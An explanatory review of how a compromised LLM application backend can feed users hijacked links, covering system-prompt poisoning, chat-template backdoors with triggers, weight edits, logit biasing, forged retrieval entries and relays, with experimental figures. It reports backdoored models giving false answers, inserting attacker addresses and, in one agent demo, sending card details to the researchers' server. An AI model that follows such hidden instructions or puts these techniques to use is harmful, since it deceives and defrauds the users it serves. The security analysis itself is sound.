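# Compromised backends of LLM applications: how tampered answers lead users to malicious links

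## How an LLM application builds an answer, and what control of each part allows

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. Most people use one through an LLM application, a product built around the model, such as a bank's help assistant, a search engine that writes summaries or a shopping adviser. The application adds its own material to the user's question, sends both to the model and often edits the response before returning it. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of attacks and defences, describes the application as an intermediary that turns the user's input into a query, obtains the model's response, processes it and presents the result.

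The backend of an LLM application is everything on the operator's side between the question and the displayed answer. It includes stored instructions, document stores, the server that runs the model, any services that pass traffic along, and the code that tidies up the result. An attacker who can change one of these parts can change what users read, while the site keeps its usual name, address and design. The attacker can give false answers or hijack links, which means inserting a web address of their choice in place of the right one or beside it. That address might lead to a copy of a bank's login page that collects passwords, or to a download that installs malicious software.

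The attacker can do all of this without access to the user's device, and the user has little information to judge the answer by. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of web security, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, that the user deals only with the visible web page, while the weaknesses lie in several layers behind it.

### One question through a bank's assistant

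Suppose a customer types "Where do I reset my password?" into a bank's help assistant. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a notation for what happens next. The paper's example is a shopping chatbot, but the notation fits the bank's assistant just as well.

1. The customer's question, P_U, arrives at the application.
2. An extraction step, f, picks out what the application needs for a search. Here f(P_U) might be "password reset".
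3. A lookup step, g, fetches matching material from the bank's own store. Here g(f(P_U)) is a help article containing the address of the real reset page.
4. An assembly step, α, joins question and article into the prompt for the model, P_A = α(P_U, g(f(P_U))). The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, goes to the model as well.
5. The model returns a raw answer, R_L.
6. A post-processing step, β, turns the raw answer into the one the customer gets, R_A = β(R_L). It might add a disclaimer, or turn a bare address into a button.

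Fetching passages in step 3 for the model to answer from is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Often the application converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a component called the retriever picks the stored passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The store of passages prepared for this kind of search is called the index.

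With L for the model, the whole chain fits on one line:

R_A = β(L(α(P_U, g(f(P_U)))))

This line omits some parts of a real system. The model server and the chat template (a small program that formats the conversation for the model) are part of L. Any relay sits on the connection to the model and handles traffic in both directions. Page rendering comes after β and turns R_A into something a customer can click.

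Because the steps are nested, whoever controls an outer step can discard whatever the inner steps produced. A change made at an inner step reaches the user only if it survives every step outside it, including a model that may paraphrase the article, leave out the link or use another passage.

### Where a link can enter or change

The system prompt is the most obvious place to plant a malicious address, because the operator uses it to tell the model what to say. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, explain that a malicious instruction typed into a single question affects the answer to that question or to similar ones, whereas an altered system prompt can affect every later user. In one of their examples, an assistant that recommends dental clinics hands out phishing links after its system prompt is tampered with. At the bank, adding a sentence with a "new" reset address might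 be enough to do the same.

Guo and Cai's formal definition requires only that the altered prompt change the answers to some set of questions while the model stays the same. They consider an attack stronger when this set is larger, but for link hijacking a small set may serve the attacker better. In *PARASITE*, Pham and Le (2025) built system prompts that produce the attacker's answer to chosen questions and leave performance on others almost intact. A bank employee who tested such an assistant by asking about opening hours would not notice the tampering.

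The chat template is a less familiar point of attack. It comes with open-weight models, whose files anyone may download, and it runs on every call to the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that fewer than ten added lines turn the template into a backdoor, a planted change that stays inactive until a chosen phrase, the trigger, appears. When the user's latest message contains the trigger, the template places hidden instructions before the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, its output is identical to the original template's. The attacks in the paper produced, among other results, answers containing addresses chosen by the attacker.

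An intruder on the bank's server could edit the template, but Fogel and colleagues describe an attacker who needs no access to that server. The attacker downloads a popular model file, alters its template and republishes the file. Every application built on that file then uses the altered template. Attackers have many opportunities to do this because volunteers produce most of the compressed model files that people run, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, held over 1.8 million files in the leading format in April 2026. A bank that rents a model through a commercial provider's interface has no template of its own for an attacker to alter.

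Fogel and colleagues also compare their attack with others, and they list system-prompt tampering as one that does not persist after someone reloads the model. Guo and Cai call it persistent. Both can be right, because Guo and Cai mean that the change carries over from user to user, while Fogel and colleagues mean that it is not part of the model file. At the bank, whether the change survives a restart depends on where the prompt is stored. If the application reads it from a database at start-up, a restart reloads the poisoned version. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American research organisation MITRE maintains, has an entry on altered agent configurations, including system prompts. It describes such changes as persisting beyond a single agent and affecting every agent that shares the configuration.

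Control of the model server allows more, though there is less evidence about links. An intruder could replace the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or interfere while the model is running. In *Manipulating Prompts and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LLM Service Providers*, Kuppa, Nicholls and Le-Khac interfered with GPT-J-6B, a small open model, as it ran. They converted chosen words into the model's internal number format and added the result to the output of one of its layers, without changing the weights. They wanted a more authoritative tone, so the experiment does not establish that an exact web address would come out intact. However, an intruder with this much access hardly needs the technique, because they could edit the finished text before it leaves the machine.

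For an attacker who can edit the index, the simplest change is to replace the web address in the genuine help article. The retriever already ranks that article first for password questions, so the attacker avoids the hard task of getting a planted passage chosen, which an attacker who can only add documents still faces. MITRE also describes a variant that places a false document inside an ordinary entry. The model treats the inner text as a separate search result, but monitoring tools register only the outer entry, and staff cannot delete the false document directly.

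Many applications reach the model through a relay, which engineers also call a router, gateway or proxy. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a relay ordinarily checks who is calling, picks an account with a model provider, attaches that account's credentials, forwards the request, returns the response and counts the usage. To do this, it has to decrypt the traffic. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, point out that encryption protects each of the two hops, but the relay holds everything in readable form between them, and the receiver cannot check where a response originated. They studied agents, LLM programs that take actions such as editing code, and altered commands rather than prose, but a relay that can rewrite a command in a response can also rewrite a link. Relays can also tamper with questions. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) examines an intermediary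 that alters an honest user's question on its way to the model to corrupt the answer.

An intruder who controls the post-processing code can hijack a link with a line or two of code that replaces the correct address in the raw answer. The model has already generated its answer by then, so neither its safety training nor filters that inspect the prompt can prevent the change. Jiang and colleagues consider a more elaborate attack at this stage, in which the intruder feeds the raw answer back to the model with instructions to rework it. That makes sense for slanting a product comparison, but it is unnecessary for swapping an address, and it reintroduces the risk that the model will refuse.

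In the last step, the customer's browser displays the answer. A link's visible words need not match its target address, and code on the page can change the target after the server has sent a correct answer. Displaying the answer in a browser can also increase the harm from earlier tampering. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025), from a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, concerns applications that pass model output to other components without adequate checks. This can allow cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in the user's browser as if it belonged to the page. Some addresses can do harm without a click. MITRE describes answers containing an image whose address points to the attacker's server. The browser requests the image automatically, and the request can carry private text from the conversation.

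The table shows how far a change to each part spreads, how long it lasts and what an investigator might find. Most entries follow from the part's position in the chain, assuming the intruder has not also altered the records.

| Part under the intruder's control | Who gets the altered link | How long it lasts | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Every user, or only those who ask a chosen question | Until someone restores the text | Changed text wherever the operator keeps the prompt |
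| Chat template | Users of every application that loads the file, once the trigger appears | Through restarts, until the operator replaces the file | A template that differs from the original publisher's |
| Model server | Users of every application the server handles | Until the operator restores weights and serving code | Changed files; with tampering during generation, the weights may be intact |
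| Index | Users whose questions bring up the altered passage | Until deletion, or a rebuild from clean documents | The passage itself, and its text in P_A |
| Relay | Anyone whose traffic passes through, or a selection | As long as the attacker holds the relay | The model provider's record differs from what the application received |
| Post-processing code | Every user, or a selection | Until the operator installs clean code | R_L and R_A differ |
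| Page rendering | Everyone who loads the altered page | Until the operator restores the page and stored copies expire | The page's code has changed; the server's record of R_A looks correct |

### Why an intruder may settle for a prompt or an index

Post-processing code gives complete control over the answer, but an intruder can often edit only the prompt. Changing the code normally requires permission to install software on the server or to alter the repository from which the bank installs it. Prompts and help articles are data that product managers and support staff edit as part of their work, so more accounts can write to them. A flaw that exposes a database may also expose the prompt and the articles, but not the code.

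Guo and Cai list three routes to a system prompt, all familiar from other kinds of software: a known flaw in the application, a weakness in a third-party library it depends on, and interception of the connection between the developer and the model. Moia and colleagues add stolen credentials and employees with privileged access. What an attacker can reach depends on the particular flaw or password.

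A change in data may also last longer before anyone looks at it. Many organisations require a second person to approve changes to code, but fewer are likely to require this for a revised help article. An attacker who works through the model also gets a surrounding explanation fitted to the customer's own words, whereas a plain substitution leaves the rest of the answer unchanged.

Safety training offers limited protection at these inner steps. It can block some overtly harmful content, but an honest bank might also instruct the model to send customers to a particular reset page, and nothing in the text shows that the address is false. Guo and Cai report that their attacks worked without jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals.

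The entry *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* (AML.T0067) in MITRE's catalogue covers adversaries who use prompts to alter parts of a response so that it appears trustworthy. The parts it names are links, recommended follow-up actions, the metadata of retrieved documents, and citations. A sub-entry distinguishes wrong citations, invented citations, and correct citations to material that the adversary supplied. The last of these describes the overwritten help article well, since the assistant would accurately cite the bank's own page.

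MITRE grades the technique "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized", which it gives to the publication of poisoned models, for example. Its companion catalogue of defences so far lists none for this entry. The entry refers specifically to prompts, so it doesn't cover post-processing code that swaps an address, which is the simplest version of the attack. A security team that worked only from this entry would watch the prompts and miss that version.

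### Insiders, outsiders and the argument from opacity

Jiang and colleagues sort attackers by what they control. An insider controls the application itself, and may be a dishonest developer or an intruder who got in through unpatched software or stolen credentials and then gained further privileges. An insider can act both before and after the model runs. An outsider doesn't control the application but poisons a database it uses, and so can act only through g. Jiang and colleagues judge the outsider less powerful, and in their tests the insider's altered system prompt did somewhat better than the poisoned database. For both threats, they assume that the user and the model provider are honest.

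The division is useful, but an attacker who breaks in can fall on either side of it, depending on what they reach. Someone who breaks into the bank's network and reaches only the article store is an outsider in this scheme. If that database also holds the system prompt, the same break-in makes them an insider.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the honest parties, the model provider and the customer, cannot detect the tampering on their own because neither has the text it would need for a comparison. The provider receives P_A, which may contain the customer's question word for word, but it has no independent copy of P_U and so cannot tell a faithful prompt from an altered one. The customer receives R_A but never sees R_L, and so cannot tell whether a wrong address came from the model or from a later change to the answer. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose a defence, Shield, in which both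 the provider and the customer sign their messages.

Nobody outside a bank can inspect the servers behind its website or its assistant. But an ordinary help page has one correct version, which a customer can compare with a friend's screen or an archived copy. An assistant writes a new answer each time and may word it differently, so a changed link address doesn't stand out among the other differences.

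The argument also covers only the two ends. The operator in the middle has access to all four texts, P_U, P_A, R_L and R_A. An honest operator who stores them where an intruder cannot edit them can detect a swap made in post-processing by comparing R_L with R_A. This check is useless if the developer is dishonest, because the culprit then holds the evidence. The insider category includes both honest operators whose systems were broken into and dishonest developers, although the two cases are very different for detection.

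Half of the argument no longer applies if the operator also runs the model, as when the bank hosts an open-weight model on its own machines or the assistant belongs to a company that trains its own models. One organisation then holds both the original question and the raw answer, and can check one against the other. The half about the customer still holds.

A signature from such an operator would also prove little to the customer. *AEX* (2026), which proposes signed statements about model responses, acknowledges that a valid signature does not rule out hidden prompts or hidden retrieval, and that if the signer is malicious, it proves only that this signer signed. A signature could still help against an intruder who had reached the post-processing code but not the signing key.

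Jiang and colleagues assume that the model provider is honest and that the application developer may not be. These assumptions conflict when one company fills both roles. Combining the roles also puts the weights, the serving code and the chat template on the operator's own network, so an intruder there has more places to plant a link.

Moia and colleagues distinguish chatbots, where they say the user fully controls what the model receives, from applications that stand between the user and the model. This seems to overstate the chatbot user's control. Guo and Cai note that many models start with a default system prompt even when nobody has supplied one. A company that runs its own chatbot can also add instructions or retrieved passages that the user never sees, which puts the user in much the same position as the bank's customer.

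### Threats that look the same to the customer

A customer who clicks a bad link in an assistant's answer cannot tell how it got there. A breached backend is one of several possible causes, which differ in who is at fault and how to fix the problem.

Indirect prompt injection does not require a breach. The attacker places instructions in a web page, email or document, and the application later reads them in normal operation. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) showed how an assistant under such instructions can offer a malicious link as further reading, where it resembles the inline links that answers usually contain. The attack's reach depends on whose assistant reads the planted text, and changing every password at the bank would not stop it. Injection is harder to distinguish from a breach when the planted text is in the application's index. MITRE's entry on content written for retrieval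 covers both text added through unauthorised access and text added by abusing the normal process for taking in documents. The text may be identical in the two cases, which differ in whether the attacker had to break in to add it.

A dishonest operator can also manipulate answers without breaking in. Kuppa and colleagues modelled a search service that adds statistics (including invented ones) and technical terms to a source it favours, so that the model will cite it more. On 70 questions in seven categories, the source's citation score rose in six categories and barely changed in the seventh. Because the system's owner intended this behaviour, restoring a clean backup would bring it back.

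A fake application has no genuine service behind it. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (2023) describes clones of ChatGPT and its website that harvest personal data or install malware. Guo and Cai describe an attacker who writes a poisoned system prompt, then builds an application around it and distributes it through an app store. Users can protect themselves from fake applications to some extent by checking the publisher and the web address. These checks don't reveal a breached backend, because the customer really is on the bank's site.

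Finally, the model may have invented the address without any attacker's involvement, since language models sometimes produce plausible addresses that do not exist. In a technique listed by MITRE, criminals ask models questions, note the invented addresses, then register them and wait for visitors. Different models have produced the same invented addresses, so an address collected from one model can be used against another model's users. An investigator can distinguish this from a breach more easily than a customer can. An invented address is already in R_L but not in the system prompt or the retrieved article, and an untouched copy of the model may well produce it again.

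## Experiments on tampering with how answers are generated

An attacker who changes what a model reads still depends on the model to pass their message on to the user. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often models do this. In most experiments, they planted a slanted opinion, a false fact or a wrong label, and in only a few did they plant a web address.

### Altered system prompts

Jiang and colleagues built a shopping assistant on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models in 2023, and asked it to compare pairs of products, such as pears and bananas. They then altered the system prompt, as an attacker might, to make the answers favour one product. This raised the share of biased answers from 2% to 97% for GPT-3.5 and from 0% to 100% for GPT-4.

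Other kinds of tampering were less reliable. Adding instructions to the customer's question produced biased answers 62% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99% with GPT-4. Sending the finished answer back to the model for reworking produced them 83% and 80% of the time. The researchers calculated these rates by reading the answers themselves. When they used GPT-3.5 as the grader instead, it classified 85% and 81% of the answers produced under altered system prompts as biased. The exact rates therefore depend on the grader, but both methods showed bias rising from almost nothing.

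Jiang and colleagues also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. An automated judge scored GPT-3.5's truthfulness at 0.81 without a system prompt and 0.27 with a malicious one, while GPT-4 fell from 0.88 to 0.12. Part of the drop came from adding any system prompt, since a neutral one lowered GPT-3.5's score to 0.70 and GPT-4's to 0.81. The malicious prompt still lowered both scores much further, and the drop was larger for GPT-4, the more capable model.

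Guo and Cai tested newer models in 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1, on tasks such as spotting spam and finding flaws in code. A direct instruction in the altered prompt worked on every model and task. For example, when the altered prompt included a claim that the code had no vulnerabilities, a model stopped reporting flaws it had found before.

A subtler method hides faulty reasoning in the worked examples that some operators include in a system prompt. One of Guo and Cai's examples compares 9.7 with 9.8 by treating the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. It reaches the right answer, so an operator who checks only the answers won't notice the flaw, but a model that copies the method will conclude that 7.18 is greater than 7.8. The attack worked well on models that answer without extended reasoning, moderately on large reasoning models and poorly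 on the smaller reasoning model. Asking the model to think step by step did not help. In the arithmetic test, the attack failed only when the user's question spelled out the correct procedure, and few people who need to ask the question could do that.

The blunt method is the relevant one for link hijacking, because an instruction to give customers a certain address is very simple. However, Guo and Cai grade their results only as highly, partly or not effective, and they describe phishing links as a scenario without testing it. The best figures on links come from attacks on the chat template, which put the attacker's text in the same privileged position.

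### Covert advertising

A company that resells access to commercial models can add text to every question its customers send. Guo, Tang and Huang (2025), in *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents*, tried this on Gemini 2.5, a Google model. They attached a list of preset answers to the user's question and instructed the model to favour the listed material without saying so. When the user asked for investment advice, the model recommended an invented gambling site.

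The paper shows six questions, all from the list, and gives no success rate. The advertising was also hardly covert, since the same list led the model to name Tokyo as the capital of Australia. Guo and colleagues write that they first noticed the method among criminals who distributed altered models to send visitors to gambling sites. For this they cite a 2023 article whose writers had themselves hidden an altered model on Hugging Face as a demonstration, so it does not document criminal use.

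*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveys lawful advertising in the assistants on the market and finds that they mostly place advertisements in clearly labelled units. It finds no publicly documented system that auctions space inside the generated text. Users who have learned to look for the label may therefore mistake an unlabelled link in an answer for the assistant's own advice.

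Users can sometimes undo a commercial slant. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, and a user's request for a comparison table, about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) long, removed the slant in all of them. According to the paper, teaching users such tricks is unlikely to help when the sponsored product is harmful. The remedy also seems a poor fit for a hijacked link. A comparison table can set a sponsored product beside its rivals, but a bank has only one correct password reset page, so a customer asking for it has nothing to compare.

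### A backdoor in the chat template

Fogel and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of planted links. Written as a formula, the conditional rule behind their backdoor is:

T′(m) = prepend(π, T(m)), if the latest user message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Here m is the conversation, T is the original template, and T′ is the altered one. The trigger is τ, and π stands for the attacker's hidden instructions, which "prepend" puts first. The check for the trigger ignores case.

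The second line makes the backdoor hard to find by testing, because a tester who doesn't type the trigger sees no change in behaviour. The attacker picks a phrase that the intended victims are likely to type unprompted. One file can hold several triggers, each with its own instructions.

To separate the effect of the backdoor from other influences, Fogel and colleagues ran each test under four conditions:

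- original template, no trigger;
- original template, with the trigger phrase;
- altered template, no trigger;
- altered template, with the trigger phrase.

The second condition tests whether the phrase alone changes the answers, and the third tests whether the altered file does harm while the backdoor is inactive. The researchers used eighteen open-weight models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

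The first attack aimed to make models give false answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions per condition, and the trigger was a polite request for precision. Average accuracy was 0.896 with the original template and no trigger. It changed by less than 0.02 on average when only the trigger or only the altered template was present, and fell to 0.148 when both were. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. For example, a model with the active backdoor said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, but the correct answer was a priest.

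The second attack inserted the attacker's web address into answers. A request for references triggered it, and the questions were ones where a reference would fit naturally. The address appeared in about 90% of answers when the instructions called for a visible link, 81% when they called for an address hidden in a comment in the page's code, which browsers do not display, and 67% when they called for an encoded address. It never appeared in the three conditions without the trigger.

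Only the visible variant matters for a person reading the answer, because nobody can click on an address in a hidden comment. The other two might help an attacker who is targeting software that processes the answer or trying to get past a filter that looks for web addresses.

The averages conceal wide differences between models, as this selection shows.

| Model | Accuracy, original template, no trigger | Accuracy, backdoor active | Answers with the visible address, backdoor active |
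|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.718 | 0.192 | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.960 | 0.072 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.972 | 0.002 | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.900 | 0.220 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.900 | 0.676 | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.928 | 0.296 | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.758 | 0.044 | 100% |

Within the Llama family, larger models carried out the hidden instructions more faithfully. Fogel and colleagues also link this compliance to general skill at following instructions, though they say their data do not establish a cause. Qwen3-4B is an exception. With the backdoor active, it still answered two thirds of the factual questions correctly, yet it included the attacker's address every time. One possible reason is that answering wrongly conflicts with the user's request, while adding a reference fits it. If so, how well a model resists giving false answers is a poor guide to how well it resists inserting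 malicious links.

Some of these figures are less precise than they look. Fogel and colleagues report testing each model with 100 prompts for the encoded variant and 200 for the hidden one, but all eighteen success rates are multiples of 20% for the first and 5% for the second. Independent prompts would be very unlikely to give such round numbers, which would fit about five distinct cases for the encoded variant and twenty for the hidden one. The rates for visible links do not show this pattern. However, Llama-3.1-8B scored 85% in the main test but 58% with the same serving software in a comparison of four such programs, possibly because that comparison counted the variants differently. The general result is secure, since nine of the eighteen models gave the visible address every time and none ever did without the trigger.

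### When the altered model can act

Fogel and colleagues also tested three of the models as agents. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, office, messaging and travel tasks, the active backdoor achieved the attacker's goal in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B. Without the trigger, the rate never rose above 0.8%.

The attack succeeded much less often against Qwen3-8B, at 19%. This model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Fogel and colleagues read that reasoning to find out why attacks failed. In about 46% of the failures, the reasoning dealt only with the user's task and not with the hidden instructions. In 28%, the model reached its text limit before acting, and in 15% it garbled the account number it was supposed to send money to. It rarely refused. The comparison is also uneven, because the other two models received ready-made commands while Qwen3-8B had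 to write its own. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that reasoning protects a model.

A second set of tests, Agent Security Bench, measured how often the agent chose a tool supplied by the attacker. The trigger's effect varied widely by model. Mistral-8B chose the attacker's tool in 83% of cases with the trigger and 3.5% without it. The rate rose less for GPT-OSS-20B, from 15% to 34%, and for Qwen3-8B, from 7% to 16%.

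Two demonstrations used unmodified agent software. In all four triggered trials of the first, a shopping agent reached the checkout of a mock store, sent the customer's (invented) card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In the second, a programming agent built a web application and, in response to a routine request from the developer, added a reference to a script at the attacker's address. Anyone who later opened the application would run that script without clicking a link, even if they had never used the model.

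### Scans that miss the change

An attacker who distributes a model file also has to get it past the checks on the site where people download it. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, which scans for known malware, unsafe ways of loading files and flaws in the model format. The scanners worked as designed but raised no warning, because a chat template is plain text containing ordinary template commands, and none of the scanners checks the instructions such text contains for the model.

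Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. The developer of LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download. Comparing a downloaded template with the original publisher's version would reveal the added lines, although many organisations make legitimate changes too.

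Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *BadTemplate* with a different design. Fogel's altered template checks for the trigger and adds the instructions only when the trigger is present, whereas BadTemplate adds its instructions to every conversation and relies on the model to detect the trigger. This makes the attack easier to find, because anyone who inspects the assembled prompt will see the addition even when the trigger is absent. It can also interfere with ordinary use. On inputs without the trigger, Mistral-Small's accuracy in sorting spam from genuine messages fell from 77% to 52%.

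BadTemplate tested attacks that force a model to give a chosen label when it sorts texts into categories, so the paper has no results on links. Success varied widely among the six open models. With a one-word trigger, Llama-3.1-70B gave the attacker's label for almost 100% of news items but only 36% of product reviews. On those reviews, the attack did no better than chance against Mistral-Small.

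Wang and colleagues also report rates of 91% to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. They treated these as closed models whose templates an outsider cannot alter, so they imitated the attack by putting the instructions in the system prompt. The results are useful evidence about altered system prompts on models much newer than Jiang's, but they don't test altered templates in commercial services.

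Hugging Face's scanners missed these templates too. The researchers then asked GPT-4o five times whether each template contained malicious instructions, and it flagged only five of forty altered templates even once. An instruction to sort certain texts into a certain category looks as harmless as one to recommend a certain web page.

### From a planted address to a harmed user

The 90% rate for visible links depends on conditions that the researchers set up themselves, including installing the altered templates on their own machines. Jiang and colleagues similarly wrote their own malicious prompts. Neither study estimates how often an attacker gains that kind of access. The Hugging Face uploads show that an altered file can get onto the site, but not how many people would download it instead of a competing copy.

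Another assumption is that users will type the trigger phrase, which every question in the triggered tests contained. In real use, the backdoor would reach only users who happened to type it, and nobody has measured how many would. A more common trigger would reach more people, but testers would also be more likely to find it by accident.

Most of the models tested are small and open-weight, because researchers can alter their files. The results for commercial models suggest that greater capability does not protect a model. GPT-4 was at least as easy to bias through its system prompt as GPT-3.5, and the larger services in BadTemplate followed the attacker's instructions more reliably than the open models did. Reasoning models were more resistant in Guo and Cai's tests, but only to faulty examples, which are a much less direct method of tampering. None of these studies planted a link through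 the system prompt of a leading commercial model from 2026.

Finally, the experiment used GPT-4o to check whether the answer contained the address, and did not test whether people would click it. The address ended in a suffix reserved for names that can never exist, and its wording suggested a login page, which is odd for a general-knowledge question. Some readers would surely have ignored it. A real attacker would choose an address that suited the topic, so the share of users who would click could be higher or lower than this example suggests.

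### Interference inside the model server

An intruder on the model server can leave the prompt alone and change the calculation. Kuppa and colleagues did this to GPT-J-6B in four steps:

1. They split their chosen words into tokens.
2. They made a list, B, with one place for every token in the model's vocabulary, and put a 1 in the places of the chosen tokens and a 0 everywhere else.
3. They multiplied B by the transpose of the unembedding matrix, W_U. The model normally uses this matrix to turn its internal numbers into scores for tokens, so the transpose carries tokens back into the internal format: B′ = B·W_Uᵀ.
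4. They added B′ to the combined output of one layer's attention heads, the parts of the model that gather information from earlier words. All later layers then worked from the altered numbers.

The injection scored 0.2333 on an index of how far the text had moved towards the authoritative personality Kuppa and colleagues wanted, against 0.1233 for a prompt requesting that personality. They call the results preliminary and the effect moderate. In their conclusion, they describe the 0.2333 as a 23% success rate, but the index is not a count of successes. The comparison also favours the injection, because GPT-J-6B is a base model from 2021, without the later training that makes models good at following prompts. A written instruction would probably do much better on a current assistant.

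Researchers have studied changing a model's weights for longer. The simplest way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Guo and colleagues, who ran the gambling-site test, also fine-tuned LLaMA 3, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 on their preset answers. This took one hour on a single consumer graphics card, and the models then reproduced almost 100% of the answers. That figure measures how well the models memorised the answers, so it does not show how they would respond if a customer phrased a question differently.

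An attacker can also edit particular weights directly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes BadEdit, which relies on the finding that some layers store knowledge rather like a dictionary, as keys that retrieve values. BadEdit adds an entry in which the trigger is the key and the attacker's text is the value. It had high success rates on models from GPT-2-XL to Llama-2-13B, with little effect on ordinary tasks. The backdoor also survived later fine-tuning, so a bank that downloaded such a model and trained it on its own help articles might not remove it.

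*Position* (2025), a paper on the dangers of model editing, cites experiments in which commonsense falsehoods, such as a kitchen remedy for COVID-19, were easier to plant in a model than false claims about specialised biology. A particular bank's reset address is a highly specialised fact, so success with simple falsehoods may not carry over to it.

By late 2026, an attacker could use another model to do the editing. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes how a researcher named Penha used Google's Gemini to edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, so that it answered an innocent question about the weather with a reply the attacker had chosen. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) examines the same ability under strict rules. The editing model receives the target's weights and a plain-language description of the desired behaviour, but it may not run the target, see test examples or compute gradients,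 the signals that normally guide training. The study assumes that the attacker can already write to the weights. This kind of automation reduces the skill an intruder needs, but they still have to gain access to the server themselves.

Another variant builds the backdoor into the network's design. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) tested such a backdoor on three models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared in the input, the backdoor altered the weights of one layer to steer the output. The model then produced the target output far more often than an untouched model would have, including in a test that made it repeat the user's question in its answer.

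Edits to a model's weights can leave evidence. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inferred what an editor had inserted from the altered weights alone, with up to 99% accuracy, and reversed up to 94% of the edits. An intruder can avoid leaving this evidence by tampering with answers without editing the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that a compromised provider could serve a different model from the one its client expects, or return prepared responses without running a model.

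### Biased token selection

The serving code offers another place to interfere, between the model's calculation and the choice of each word. A model generates an answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p = e^z / (e^z + S)

Here z is the token's logit, and S is the sum of e raised to the logit of each of the other tokens. The serving code then picks a token according to these probabilities. *Strategic Deflection* (2025) describes attacks that change the logits just before this step. The attacks are usually meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, by raising the logits of tokens that begin a compliant answer or lowering those of tokens that begin a refusal. The same method could favour the tokens of a web address, but none of the experiments described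 here measured that.

A token's odds are the probability that it is chosen divided by the probability that it is not. This equals e^z / S, where z is the token's logit and S is the sum of e^logit over all the other tokens. If an intruder adds 5 to z, the odds become e^(z+5) / S, which is e^5, or about 148, times what they were. A token with a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. Multiplying by 148 raises the odds to about 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%.

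Many systems always choose the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. In such a system, the boosted token would go from almost never appearing at that point to always appearing, since no other token can exceed 40%. The boost has little effect where the token was very unlikely to begin with. A probability of one in a million rises only to about one in 6,700, so most of the answer would read normally.

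A whole address is harder to produce than a single token. If an address consists of eight tokens and the boost raises the probability of each from 1% to 60%, random selection yields the complete address less than 2% of the time (0.6^8). A boost of 10 instead of 5 raises each token to about 99.6% and the complete address to about 96%. A boost that strong would also push pieces of the address into other sentences, unless the intruder's code applied it only where a link belonged.

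## Experiments on tampering with what is retrieved

An attacker can change the documents a model answers from without changing the model or its instructions. The attack works only if the retriever picks the planted passage and the model uses it. Researchers have measured both steps, usually by planting false facts and occasionally by planting links.

### How a forged entry reaches the top of the list

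Many retrievers compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length 1, this is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the bank customer's question, "Where do I reset my password?", has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and the genuine help page has (0.6, 0.8). The page's score is:

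0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

An index entry holds a vector and its text, and this kind of ranking uses only the vector. An intruder with write access to the index can therefore store a false page under the question's own vector. The page's score is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, the highest possible, so it ranks first regardless of its text. Recomputing the vector from the text would expose the mismatch.

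The forged entry can outrank the genuine page even if the intruder hasn't guessed the customer's exact words. If another customer's phrasing gave the vector (0.75, 0.66), for example, the forged entry would score about 0.997 and the genuine page about 0.979.

An outsider has a harder job, because the bank's own embedding model calculates the vector of any document they submit. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) studies this kind of attacker, who chooses the words of a passage but cannot alter the retriever or read the rest of the collection. To outrank the genuine page, the outsider must write text that scores above 0.96 and still contains the false message. One crude method is to begin the passage with the question.

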